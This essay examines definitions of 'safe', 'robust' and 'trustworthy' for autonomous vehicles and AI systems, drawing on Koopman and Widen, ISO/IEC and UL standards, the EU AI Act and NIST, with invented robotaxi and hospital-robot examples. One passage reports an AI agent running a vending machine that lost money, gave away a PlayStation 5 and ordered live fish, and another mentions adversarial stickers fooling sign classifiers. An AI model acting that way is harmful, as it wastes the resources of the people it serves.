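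Total deaths can also fall even if the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. Suppose the average human-driven car has a death rate of 100 on some scale. A new car with automatic emergency braking has a rate of 80 when a person drives it and 90 when the computer does. The company can truthfully advertise 10% fewer deaths than human drivers cause, although switching on its software raises the rate by 12.5%. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the braking system makes up for the computer's mistakes. They cite Noah Goodall's estimate that early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off.

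They also object to leaving out crashes that were legally someone else's fault. A fleet that brakes for no visible reason might be rear-ended twice as often as human drivers without ever being legally at fault. They therefore want a fleet to beat human drivers both on the crashes it causes and on all crashes. They also want almost no negligent driving, however good the fleet's average. Courts judge the particular act, and a person who has saved a thousand lives doesn't get "a coupon for one free homicide". On this view, a fleet's good record should not excuse a robotaxi that kills someone by running a red light.

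### Four jobs that the human driver used to do

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* traces the incidents to four kinds of work that older standards could leave to the person at the wheel.

Human drivers cope with hazards that nobody listed in advance. ISO 21448 allows developers to correct hazards after release, but it assumes they have already found enough of them to make the remaining risk reasonable. This may be impossible if the risk is spread over many rare events. Suppose the taxi company's cars face 10,000 different hazards, each of which arises once in 100 million hours of driving. On average, the cars would then meet one of these hazards every 10,000 hours. In a million hours of testing, the company would meet about 100 of them, and fixing all 100 would lower the rate by only 1%. Koopman and Widen therefore want the definition of safety work to include managing known gaps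 and correcting new problems for as long as the vehicle is in use. UL 4600 already requires developers to monitor vehicles on the road for this purpose.

Human drivers also notice when conditions are too bad to go on. A driverless car has to detect this itself, and a learned system may be unable to detect that it has met something outside its training. If few people in the training data wore yellow, it may not recognise that a construction worker in yellow is directing traffic, or even that the worker is a person. It may classify the tape around an emergency scene as harmless plastic. In a related problem with human-supervised cars, US regulators investigated a pattern of at least 14 collisions between partly automated cars and emergency vehicles, with 15 injuries and one death. Koopman and Widen link the eventual recall to weak enforcement of the conditions in which drivers could use the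 system and the attention they had to pay.

A third job is adapting to other road users. A human driver who sees a huge fire a few blocks ahead may take another route, while a robotaxi may carry on and get in the way. A car maker's safety team can't analyse every effect that its vehicles have on a city's services. Koopman and Widen suggest simple limits on behaviour instead. For example, a robotaxi should leave the traffic lane when a fire engine with its siren on is near, whatever collision risk its software calculates. It should also avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck.

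The last job is to obey the law and meet ethical duties that can't be reduced to a risk figure. Rolling through stop signs could conceivably reduce overall risk by preventing some rear-end collisions. Koopman and Widen would still expect people to reject it, because the manufacturer would be programming cars to break traffic law. The manufacturer could also face a negligence claim if a car rolled through and hit a pedestrian it had not detected.

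### The proposed definitions

Koopman and Widen propose six linked definitions, paraphrased here:

| Term | Proposed meaning | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Any adverse outcome, including injury to people or animals, damage to property, the environment or the system itself, and negative effects on society | Adds burdens on the public; blame makes no difference |
| Risk | The probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, combined with how important the consequences are to stakeholders | "Importance" replaces severity, and patterns count |
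| Safety constraint | A limit that stakeholder requirements impose on risk or on other aspects of the system | New term |
| Safety engineering | A methodical process of making sure that a system meets all its safety constraints throughout its life | Continues after release; testing alone is not enough |
| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that this work has made the system meet a comprehensive set of constraints | Drops the reference to a given environment |
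| Acceptable | Meets all safety constraints, as a safety case shows | Failing one constraint is enough to fail |

The most important change is that a system must meet several limits instead of only reducing one quantity. The taxi company's cars might have to injure people at a lower rate than local human drivers, cause no increase in pedestrian injuries, stop fully at stop signs, and clear the way for a fire engine within thirty seconds. If they injured almost nobody but took two minutes to clear the way, they would not be acceptable. Absence of unreasonable risk and positive risk balance, the older criteria, remain useful because each can be one of the limits.

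"Importance" allows stakeholders to treat ten similar injuries as more than ten times as bad as one, for example because the tenth shows that the company did nothing after the first nine. The term also makes risk harder to calculate, because engineers can estimate how often a taxi will break someone's leg but would have to ask people how much a pattern of broken legs matters to them.

A note under the definition of "acceptable" advises writers to avoid "safe" on its own. It allows "acceptably safe" where that is clearer, though Koopman and Widen prefer "has acceptable safety". This advice goes further than Guide 51, which objects to "safe" mainly as an uninformative label. The longer phrases at least prompt readers to ask who finds the risk acceptable. But changing "Our vehicle is safe" to "Our vehicle has acceptable safety" would tell the taxi company's customers very little unless the company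 also published the list of limits.

The definition of "acceptable" also allows two identical taxis to differ in acceptability because only one has a safety case. Requiring a safety case makes sense for permission to operate, since a regulator shouldn't have to take an undocumented vehicle on trust, but the definition works less well as a description of the vehicle itself.

### Leaving the intended environment

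UL 4600 took its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard, DefStan 00-56. By that definition, a safety case shows that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, asks whether this definition is broken, since environments change and nobody defines them completely. Suppose the taxi's safety case covers only dry weather, and it rains heavily on a day forecast to be sunny. The argument in the safety case is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the conditions the passengers are now riding in.

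Koopman and Widen removed the phrase for this reason. When a pilot or driver kept the machine within its limits, a safety case could rely on their judgment. For a driverless car, someone has to show that the vehicle will not start in the wrong conditions and will respond acceptably if conditions change during a trip. The safety case may still assign the task to people where appropriate, such as staff who ground the fleet before a storm.

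They write that acceptable safety must be assured "regardless of the real-world environment", which is too strict if taken literally, because no taxi can drive acceptably through a flash flood. They presumably mean that the taxi must react reasonably. Even if the definition leaves out the environment, a claim about the company's injury rate still depends on it, because the rate varies with where and when the cars drive. A claim should therefore still state its operational design domain, and add what happens at the edge of that domain. The taxi company might write that, if rain becomes too heavy for its sensors, the car will detect this within ten seconds and park outside the traffic lanes within two minutes, which testers could readily start checking by spraying a car with a hose.

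Koopman's slides from June 2025 suggest a smaller change. Their definition still refers to a specific environment, but Koopman also asks who prevents misuse and who handles a departure from that environment, and regards the safety case as incomplete without answers. This may be the better wording, because it adds the missing duty and still shows where the performance figures apply.

Neither version settles how much risk is acceptable while the taxi is leaving its domain. Experts at an April 2024 seminar that Koopman co-organised said that operational design domains were poorly specified and inconsistent across the industry, and called this a critical issue. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* that the group also saw a need for a common understanding of the risk while a vehicle is leaving its domain.

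### How much "loss" should include

The new definition of loss is broad enough to include noise, traffic jams and unemployment among taxi drivers, since all of these can be negative effects on society. The definition of a safety constraint is broader still, because it covers limits on any aspect of the system and doesn't mention harm. If the city required all robotaxis to be yellow so that tourists could find them, that requirement would be a safety constraint under this definition.

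Koopman and Widen partly answer this by saying that calling something a loss doesn't mean it makes a system unacceptable, and that some industries may give certain losses very little weight. In the later essay, Koopman also separates safety limits from other conditions for success, such as passenger comfort, profit and service for people with limited mobility. But the published definitions don't include that distinction, so a reader who has only the definitions can't apply it.

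One of the essay's safety limits applies the idea very broadly, requiring that robotaxis not increase the total harm from transport, for example by adding traffic or by drawing passengers away from buses, which are much safer than cars. Koopman therefore prefers to measure harm per head of population rather than per mile. A reader commented that some of the extra trips would have value because people could not make them before. A strict 40 mph limit on interstate highways would also prevent crashes, but few people would accept it. The reader's point seems right. Whether a city should accept more exposure to traffic in exchange for more mobility is a question about transport policy, and calling it a safety constraint doesn't make the taxi company competent to answer it.

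In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) draw a narrower boundary for AI systems. They would include psychological harm as well as physical harm, but leave out systemic harm, such as discrimination or damage to democratic institutions. They argue that engineers can't identify and estimate systemic harms with existing methods, because these harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy. They also argue that including them would make safety mean the absence of everything bad. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who points out that nobody expects the US workplace safety regulator to prevent discrimination at work.

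They think psychological harm is more manageable because researchers already have ways to measure distress. The law also provides a precedent, since Britain's Online Safety Act defines harm as physical or psychological. (DefStan 00-56 includes psychological injury too, so the idea isn't new to safety engineering.) They analyse abusive output from a chatbot as an example. A diagram puts the output in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with protective measures on both sides. More adversarial testing might prevent some of the output, and limiting how much people can use the chatbot might reduce the distress it causes.

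Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm broadly enough to include temporary frustration. In response to the concern that this definition also overreaches, they say that a system can cause some frustration and still be safe, provided the risk is acceptable. Koopman and Widen could say much the same about their broad definition of loss. Both proposals count many kinds of harm, so whether a system is safe depends mostly on the accepted limit.

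For the taxi company, the York boundary would include a passenger's lasting anxiety after a near miss, and a delayed ambulance, because the patient may suffer physical harm. It would leave the concentration of incidents in a poor district to ethics. The practical argument for doing so is weaker for vehicles than for chatbots, because counting injuries by district, or by whether the victim was walking, is far easier than measuring what a language model does to democracy, and probably easier than measuring distress. A more useful test for vehicles is whether someone can identify the people affected, explain how the vehicle contributes to the harm, and count the events. Pedestrian injuries and blocked fire engines pass this test, but it is much more doubtful whether the decline of a bus network because of robotaxis does.

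Fearnley and colleagues also want to distinguish "safe AI" from "ethical AI". On their account, an ethical system must be safe and meet further requirements, so ethical systems are a subset of safe ones, although they describe safe systems as a subset of ethical ones. A company that shows its taxis are safe in the York sense would therefore need a separate claim to show that it treats every neighbourhood fairly.

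### Who sets the limits, and what happens when they conflict

The proposed definitions refer to "stakeholders" without specifying who they are. Firefighters and pedestrians clearly qualify, but so might rival taxi drivers who want a limit on the size of the fleet. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E avoids the problem by having an identified authority accept the risk. In Britain, as Nolte and colleagues explain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a government minister responsible for setting safety principles. Koopman and Widen name no such authority. If UL 4600 adopted their terms, whoever writes the safety case would presumably still choose which demands to include. Outsiders could at least criticise the choice more easily, because the fire department could see whether its requirement was included.

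Koopman rejects trading one limit against another when they compete. The essay borrows "satisficing" from the economist Herbert Simon, who proposed looking for a solution that is good enough on every requirement instead of the best possible one. For example, people in a sealed room need both air and water, and extra air doesn't make up for a lack of water. Koopman explains in the interview with Autonomous Vehicle International that engineers may optimise for other goals only once a design meets every limit.

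This works only if some design can meet all the limits, and the San Francisco incidents show how they might conflict. A rule that a robotaxi must clear the lane quickly would help fire engines, but it would also have favored the Cruise car pulling over with a person underneath it. A rule that a car must never move after a collision until it has located everyone involved would have protected that pedestrian, but could leave another robotaxi blocking an ambulance. Both rules are sensible, and the definitions don't specify which takes priority. Before release, somebody has to write the exception that the car must clear the lane unless a person may be under or beside it.

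According to Nolte and colleagues, the German regulation on approving autonomous vehicles requires that their operation neither impair traffic safety or flow nor endanger anyone's life and limb. No useful car can meet both demands, so taken literally the regulation forbids autonomous vehicles to operate at all. Koopman mostly avoids this problem by comparing the vehicle with a competent human driver and by allowing justified exceptions to traffic rules. Writers of safety constraints should do the same, because two absolute limits can conflict.

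Limits that protect particular groups also raise a statistical problem. Koopman and Widen list road workers, children, elderly people, cyclists, people with darker skin and several other groups who should not bear more risk. Suppose a regulator checks twenty such groups separately, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an increase. If the checks are independent, a fleet that poses no extra risk to any group still has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The regulator can require stronger evidence in each check, but then it will need more miles, and perhaps more injuries, before it detects a real increase.

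### New words or a wider reading of the old ones

Nolte and colleagues responded to the proposal in February 2025 and doubted that it needed a new term. They argued that existing definitions of risk already allow for more than net harm. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and an objective can be almost anything. They also object that "loss" mainly moves the complexity to another word and describes the effects of harm instead of the harm itself. They would define harm as the violation of stakeholders' values, which include physical wellbeing and mobility.

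Their version accounts better for the taxi's usefulness. If mobility is a value, a car that refuses to move in light rain harms its passengers a little, and engineers must weigh that harm against the risk of a crash. Under Koopman and Widen's approach, engineers can't make that trade-off once a limit is fixed. But people's values are at least as open-ended as their losses, and someone still has to decide whose values count and how to rank them.

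Koopman and Widen argue that companies will choose whichever reading of the old words is cheapest to comply with, and the robotaxi incidents support them. Defenders of reinterpretation usually reply that careful engineers can read the words broadly without changing them, but a company that reads "harm" as injury to people can leave blocked fire engines out of its analysis and still follow the text. Nolte and colleagues also have to go beyond Guide 51's definition of harm to make their approach work, so they too are proposing a change to the text, though to a different word.

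Standards bodies show little sign of having taken up either change. The current edition of UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is older than the proposal. It already covers a small part of what the proposal asks for, because UL added requirements for how a vehicle behaves after an incident, months before the dragging in San Francisco. Koopman and Widen accept that ISO 26262 may reasonably keep narrower terms, as long as a company using the broader ones can still comply with it. Anyone may propose a revision to UL 4600 and comment on others, but only members of its technical committee vote, according to *Autonomous Vehicles*, a page from ULSE, which develops the standard. Companies follow UL 4600 voluntarily, so a new definition would bind only those that chose to adopt it.

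ULSE's own publicity does not follow the advice about "safe". On one page, ULSE writes that self-driving cars built to safety standards and used as intended are "typically safer than human-operated cars". On another, it reports 9.1 crashes per million miles for self-driving cars and 4.1 for conventional ones. Both statements could be true if the first is about serious injuries and the second about crashes of any kind, but ULSE does not specify the vehicles, places or years on either page.

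## Replacing "robust" with a testable claim

A company that follows the advice about "safe" might call its taxi "robust" instead. "Robust" sounds more technical but is just as vague. It means that something about the taxi stays steady when something else changes, but it doesn't specify what stays steady or what changes.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, call these two blanks "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The first is the performance that must stay stable, such as the share of pedestrians that the taxi's camera software detects. The second is the perturbation, a change in the system's input or surroundings, such as rain, that may disrupt its performance. Nobody can test the claim "our pedestrian detector is robust", but "our detector still finds pedestrians in the rain" at least specifies a condition to test under.

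### Range and tolerance

A tester would still need to know how much rain the claim covers, and how many more pedestrians the detector may miss before the claim counts as false. Tamponi and colleagues draw on a philosophical account in which a target is robust to a modifier if changes in the modifier, within a stated range, don't change the target by more than a stated tolerance. Here the target is the detection rate and the modifier is the weather. The right tolerance depends on how serious a mistake would be, so it should be smaller for a program that helps doctors make decisions than for a spam filter.

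The international definition has neither limit. ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard on neural networks, describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances" (ISO/IEC, 2025). No camera can do that with its lens covered. The draft treats the phrase as a general goal and requires developers to specify the perturbations that the system is meant to withstand, and to set and justify thresholds.

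Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that no useful system can keep one kind of unlimited promise. Suppose the company promises that altering an image by less than some fixed amount will never change the detector's answer, whatever the image shows. Imagine morphing a picture of a street with a pedestrian into a picture of the same street empty, through a series of realistic images that each differ from the previous one by less than that amount. The detector answers "pedestrian" for the first image, so it must give the same answer for the second, then the third, and eventually for the empty street. If such a series connects any two realistic images, a detector that keeps the promise gives the same answer for every realistic image.

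A working detector therefore has to change its answer somewhere, and near that point a tiny change in the image will change the answer. Hornischer thinks a probabilistic notion of robustness is a promising way to address this problem. A claim about how often the detector misses pedestrians fits this approach because it allows some answers to change.

### Incompatible uses of the word

Researchers fill in the blanks differently, often without saying so. Tamponi and colleagues collect uses that include the following:

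| What has to stay stable | What changes |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on test data held back during training | Nothing except the individual examples |
| Accuracy on images | Noise, blur or other natural corruption |
| Performance in general | The place or population that the data come from |
| Correct answers | Input that somebody designed to cause a mistake |
| The category a program assigns to a text | Some of the words in the text |
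| Performance in general | Errors in the model's own parameters |

The first use of "robust", for a good score under typical conditions, differs from the others because in the ISO/IEC draft such a score counts as performance. Robustness there concerns what happens to that performance when conditions get worse. A developer who reports 99% accuracy on held-out images and calls the detector robust may not have tested it under any perturbation.

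Stable answers are also different from stable performance. A detector that never reports a pedestrian gives perfectly stable answers. Another detector might miss 1% of pedestrians both before and after a camera upgrade, but miss different people each time. Its miss rate is stable although many of its answers have changed. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* objects that the usual practice of measuring robustness with metrics like accuracy lacks a theoretical justification. For the taxi, the miss rate is still the more useful figure, because a missed pedestrian is no safer if the detector also missed them before the upgrade.

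### One kind of robustness without another

A system can be robust to weather and dirt but not to an attacker who looks for its weak points. Hornischer mentions the well-known case of a small sticker that makes a program classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Suppose one sticker pattern in a million has this effect. Random dirt will almost never form such a pattern, so the program may do very well in tests with dirty signs. But an attacker can use a computer to search for the pattern and then print it.

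Conversely, a program trained against known attacks may still fail in fog. Some design choices help in one respect and hurt in another. Tamponi and colleagues cite research in which batch normalisation, a common step in training neural networks, improved accuracy but made some models more vulnerable to attack.

They also compare two medical programs that use the same general type of neural network to detect disease in images. One identifies kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it with six kinds of deliberate manipulation. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on images from the United States, where the patients and the mix of lung conditions were different. Both groups measured how well the program separated diseased from healthy cases before and after the change. Each could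 report good results as "robustness", but a hospital in another country that bought the kidney program on that basis would not know whether it works on its own patients.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the taxi company tests its pedestrian detector by day on the streets it serves. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Condition | Pedestrians in the test | Missed | Miss rate |
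|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Light rain | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% |
| Glare from a low sun | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12% |

Before the test, the company decided that no condition may raise the miss rate more than one percentage point above the rate in clear weather. Setting the tolerance first meant the company could not choose one to fit the results. Light rain raised the rate by half a point. With this many pedestrians, the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 0.2 to 0.8 points, so the result is within the tolerance even allowing for chance. Glare raised the rate by 11 points, which exceeds the tolerance.

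The data support this claim: "In daytime tests on the streets we serve, our detector missed 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 1.5% in light rain. We tolerate an increase of up to one percentage point over the clear-weather rate, so the result in light rain is acceptable. Under glare from a low sun, the detector missed 12%, which exceeds our tolerance."

"Robust to weather" would have hidden what the second sentence reports, and an average can hide it too. If 90% of the pedestrians the taxi meets are in clear weather, 8% in light rain and 2% in glare, the overall miss rate is 1.26%. That looks fine, but the 2% of pedestrians in glare account for nearly a fifth of the misses. If the company adds rush-hour trips and the shares become 80%, 10% and 10%, the overall rate rises to 2.15% without any change to the software. The ISO/IEC draft gives the similar example of a speech recogniser that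 is designed for equal numbers of men and women and performs differently when 80% of the speakers are men.

The phrase also covers conditions that nobody tested, such as snow and fog. The two tested conditions may also have a worse effect together, for instance when the sun comes out over a wet road. The ISO/IEC draft requires developers to test perturbations separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations.

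The company's choice of performance measure matters as much as its choice of weather. Suppose one image in a hundred contains a pedestrian and the detector never reports one that isn't there. It then classifies 99.99% of images correctly in clear weather and 99.88% under glare. The company could truthfully state that glare lowers accuracy by only 0.11 percentage points, even though the detector misses twelve times as many pedestrians under glare.

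The miss rate can also mislead, because a detector that reports a pedestrian in every image misses nobody but would make the taxi keep braking for shadows. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that choices about how to measure accuracy determine which errors get priority and how risks are distributed. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a video filter for children, which should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through, while a shop might accept false alarms to catch most shoplifters. For the taxi, the claim should probably give both the misses and the false alarms in each condition.

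### Why a robust component does not make a system safe

Robustness compares performance with a baseline, and that baseline may be poor. For example, a detector that misses 30% of pedestrians in every kind of weather is very robust to weather. Even an excellent detector can't help if the taxi's planning software doesn't use its output or the brakes respond too late.

A system can also be acceptable even if one of its components is not robust. Suppose the taxi has a second sensor that misses 2% of pedestrians under glare. If the camera and the sensor miss people independently, both miss the same person in 0.24% of cases. But if the camera also misses everyone the sensor misses, perhaps because those people are half hidden behind parked vans, the figure is 2%. Testing the camera and the sensor separately can't show which figure is right, so they have to be tested together.

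The result may also depend on the hardware. Developers sometimes adapt a neural network to run on a cheaper or faster chip that calculates with fewer digits, and the ISO/IEC draft recommends checking whether the adapted version still meets its thresholds. A robustness claim should therefore identify the version installed in the car.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust (Article 15) but doesn't define robustness. High-risk systems include those that decide on university admissions or assess creditworthiness. Road vehicles come under separate EU approval rules, so Article 15 doesn't bind the taxi company directly. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

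Under the Article, such a system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. It must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Developers may achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans. If the system keeps learning in use, they must also address the risk that its biased outputs feed back into its later decisions. A further paragraph requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter the system's behaviour.

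Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) examine each of these terms in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. (Henrik Nolte is not the Nolte who reviewed definitions of safety and risk in automated driving.) They find that the Act uses "robustness" for resistance to accidental causes and puts deliberate attacks under cybersecurity, whereas machine-learning researchers call both robustness. The Act is also inconsistent, because its recitals, which explain its purpose, refer to "technical robustness", and one of them includes resistance to attempts to alter the system's use. Nolte, Rateike and Finck think this wording is left over from 2019 ethics guidelines. A developer who writes "robust within the meaning of the AI Act" should therefore say whether the claim covers attacks.

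"Appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" also seem to set different levels. Nolte, Rateike and Finck read the second as specifying the first, so that the appropriate level of robustness is the highest possible, given the system's purpose, the state of the art and the Act's other requirements. This reasonably reconciles the two phrases, and the Act does accept some remaining risk. But their reading gives developers no point at which they can stop improving robustness, a problem medical device makers also had with reducing risk "as far as possible".

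The Act doesn't define "consistently" or "lifecycle". Researchers often measure consistency by how much a score varies over time, so a detector that misses 12% of pedestrians every month counts as perfectly consistent. "Lifecycle" might begin with the first design or with the first customer. The Act also leaves the choice of accuracy metric to the developer. Nolte, Rateike and Finck warn that a model may look more robust by some metrics than by others, as the taxi's detector did in glare. They want standards and guidelines to settle these points.

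Article 15 refers to whole systems, while most of the research is about models. Nolte, Rateike and Finck conclude that developers must assess each component and then combine the results, though they acknowledge that components may depend on one another. That dependence can matter a lot, as the example of the camera and the second sensor shows.

Gardhouse and colleagues raise a different problem, which concerns AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many actions with little supervision. They consider robustness the most suitable of the Article's measures for agents, but think the Act treats it too narrowly, as resilience to technical faults. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave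 away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. It was not robust to a new group of customers, and a backup component would not have helped because nothing had broken. A vending machine isn't a high-risk system, but an agent that allocates public housing could fail in a similar way.

### Twenty-four versions of the same requirement

Van der Jeught (2026) notes in *The duty to compare language versions of EU law* that every language version of EU law has equal legal force. A corpus study, *Do Differences in the Language Versions of the AI Act Lead to...*, compares how the 24 official versions express "accuracy" and "robustness" and examines whether the differences affect technical requirements and legal assessments. A developer who builds a test around the English word may be relying on a shade of meaning that the German or Polish text lacks.

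Comparing language versions can also help show whether two terms differ in meaning. The English text requires "appropriate" cybersecurity for high-risk systems but "adequate" cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models, which might suggest a lower standard for those models. Nolte, Rateike and Finck point out that the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use the same word in both places, so the two English words probably mean the same thing.

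### The unfinished standards

The EU expects harmonised standards to supply the missing detail. A system that follows these European standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover, so developers have a strong reason to use them. The Commission originally asked for them by 30 April 2025.

Work on the European robustness standard has barely begun. In 2025 the European committee planned to cover accuracy and robustness in one document, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. The committee has since separated the two subjects. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on a standard for robustness alone, prEN 18229-5, and the same date for accuracy. A third document, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity, covers deliberate attacks. It has been out for comment since May 2026, and publication is planned for January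 2027. The division follows the Act's wording, but a developer who wants to know whether a detector is "robust" in the researchers' sense will need all three documents.

Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July overview from Luxembourg, lists the quality management standard as published and those on risk management, cybersecurity and data quality as drafts. In the Council of the EU's text of the amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the second recital mentions the late standards.

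The international ISO/IEC 24029 series is further along, although it covers only neural networks. Part 1 is an overview, which CEN-CENELEC adopted in December 2023 as the technical report *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Part 2, from 2023, covers mathematical proofs of robustness, and Part 3 covers statistical tests like those in the detector example. Voting on the draft of Part 3 had closed by 28 April 2026, and ISO/IEC still list it as under development.

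### General rules and sector-specific ones

Before the draft of Part 3 appeared, Tamponi and colleagues doubted that Part 3 could be specific enough for every use. The draft partly resolves this doubt by requiring developers to supply the missing details. But it doesn't list those details, so a company could follow the procedure for rain and never consider glare.

They propose keeping general standards for shared terms and principles, and adding standards for each sector. A sector standard would list the perturbations that matter there, their causes, and suitable tests. The European standards bodies would also maintain a collection of recommended methods and benchmarks, and developers could suggest additions between official revisions. This would help with new techniques, though companies may be reluctant to share a test that their own product failed.

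One could reply that a law covering every sector has to stay general. Legislators can't write miss rates for pedestrian detectors and error rates for exam-marking software into the same article, and any figure they chose would soon be out of date. Tamponi and colleagues report that the Commission's Joint Research Centre takes a similar view of the standards, preferring a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. This is also more practical, because the committee is already late with one robustness standard and may not be able to produce many more.

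The reply is right about the law, but a general rule doesn't have to be vague. It could require every developer to state which performance stays stable, against which perturbations, over what range and within what tolerance. These four requirements apply to both pedestrian detectors and exam-marking software, and a tester can check the answers. Tamponi and colleagues are still right that developers would choose the answers themselves and could leave out the conditions in which their systems do badly. A short list of mandatory perturbations for each sector, including glare for pedestrian detectors, would therefore be worth having even if the committee never sets thresholds.

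## Replacing "trustworthy" with separate claims

A developer who stops using "safe" and "robust" may use "trustworthy" instead. This is a broader claim, because the main official definitions of the word cover safety and robustness as well as privacy, fairness and several other properties. A hospital delivery robot illustrates more of these properties than the taxi does. Suppose the robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards in locked drawers, navigates with cameras, and shares the corridors with patients, some of whom are frail.

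### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

Trust is an attitude. For example, nurses trust a robot if they are willing to depend on it even though something might go wrong. Trustworthiness is whatever makes the robot deserve that trust, and assurance supplies the evidence that it does.

*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) illustrates the difference between the first two with Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Alemi's patients very probably trusted their doctor because they did not know this. Patients also make the opposite mistake, for example when prejudice about race or gender stops them from trusting a competent doctor.

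The robot could have any one of trust, trustworthiness and assurance without the other two. If it has a friendly voice, nurses may trust it even though it often goes to the wrong ward and nobody has tested it. A well-built prototype may deserve trust even though the porters refuse to use it and its developer has no records to show them. The robot could also have assurance without being trustworthy, because careful evidence can mislead. If the claim is that it goes to the wrong ward no more than once in 1,000 trips, a robot slightly worse than that still has nearly a 5% chance of completing 3,000 test trips without a mistake. The hospital would then have good evidence for a false claim, and staff who dislike robots might still distrust it.

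A company can also raise trust in a product just by changing how it describes it. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, showed more than 450 people pairs of invented AI products and asked which one they would sooner trust. Each product had four descriptions, two fairly technical and two in the style of excited news reports, and each participant saw one at random. The description influenced some people's answers, although the products didn't exist and so couldn't have been trustworthy.

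More trust isn't always better. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, want users to follow a system when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong, which requires some distrust as well as trust. Suppose the robot at first brings the wrong medicine once in 1,000 deliveries, and wary nurses forget to check the label only 1% of the time. If the robot's errors and the nurses' lapses are independent, a wrong medicine gets past the nurses once in 100,000 deliveries. An update then reduces the robot's errors to one in 5,000 deliveries, but the nurses come to trust it and skip the check 10% of the time. Wrong medicines now get past them once in 50,000 deliveries, twice as often as before.

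*Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* (2024) calls trust naive when it comes only from watching a machine perform well, because such trust assumes that the future will be like the past. Peters and Visser cite advice to show users examples of a system's failures and tell them its limits. A hospital that followed this advice might lower nurses' trust and make patients safer.

### Three official definitions

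*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by an expert group that advised the European Commission, defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and in its social setting. The guidelines set seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the wellbeing of society and the environment (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, 2023).

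The vocabulary ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022) defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes several definitions from that vocabulary but describes trustworthiness with a list. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair.

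| Definition | What a system needs | Difficulty for an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | All three of lawful, ethical and robust | "Ethical" alone covers several principles that can conflict |
| ISO/IEC | To meet expectations, and a way to check that it does | Stakeholders may expect opposite things |
| NIST | A balance of seven characteristics that suits the context | The framework sets no thresholds |

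The three definitions differ on what happens when one part fails. As The IT Law Wiki summarises the EU guidelines, each of their three components is necessary but not sufficient, so a robot that breaks data protection law isn't trustworthy however well it drives. NIST treats trustworthiness as a matter of degree. The ISO/IEC definition makes trustworthiness depend on who the stakeholders are. If the hospital's managers expect the robot to record everything and the patients expect it to record nothing, no robot can meet both expectations. The ISO/IEC definition also includes "verifiable", which makes assurance part of trustworthiness, much as Koopman and Widen make a safety case part of "acceptable". Under this definition, the good prototype without records would not be trustworthy.

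All three definitions combine several properties, and a change to the robot can improve one property while making another worse. Suppose the manufacturer lowers the resolution of the cameras so that nobody can recognise a patient's face in the images. The robot protects privacy better, but it may now miss a walking stick on the floor. None of the definitions determines whether the new version is more trustworthy.

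NIST comes closest to a rule when it describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". But identifying the weakest characteristic requires a common scale, and there is no obvious one for late deliveries and stored faces. In the same passage, NIST accepts that organisations will have to trade characteristics against each other. It gives examples such as privacy techniques that make a system less accurate when data are scarce. NIST adds that analysis can reveal such a trade-off, but how to resolve it depends on the values at stake.

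Splitting "trustworthy" into NIST's items still leaves "safe" imprecise. NIST again uses the ISO/IEC vocabulary, which says that under defined conditions, a system should not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. A heavy robot in a corridor full of frail people always endangers someone a little. Guide 51's definition allows for this because it excludes only risk that is not tolerable, but the wording that NIST borrows does not mention tolerable risk. Someone who claims the "safe" item therefore faces the same questions as someone who claims that a taxi is safe.

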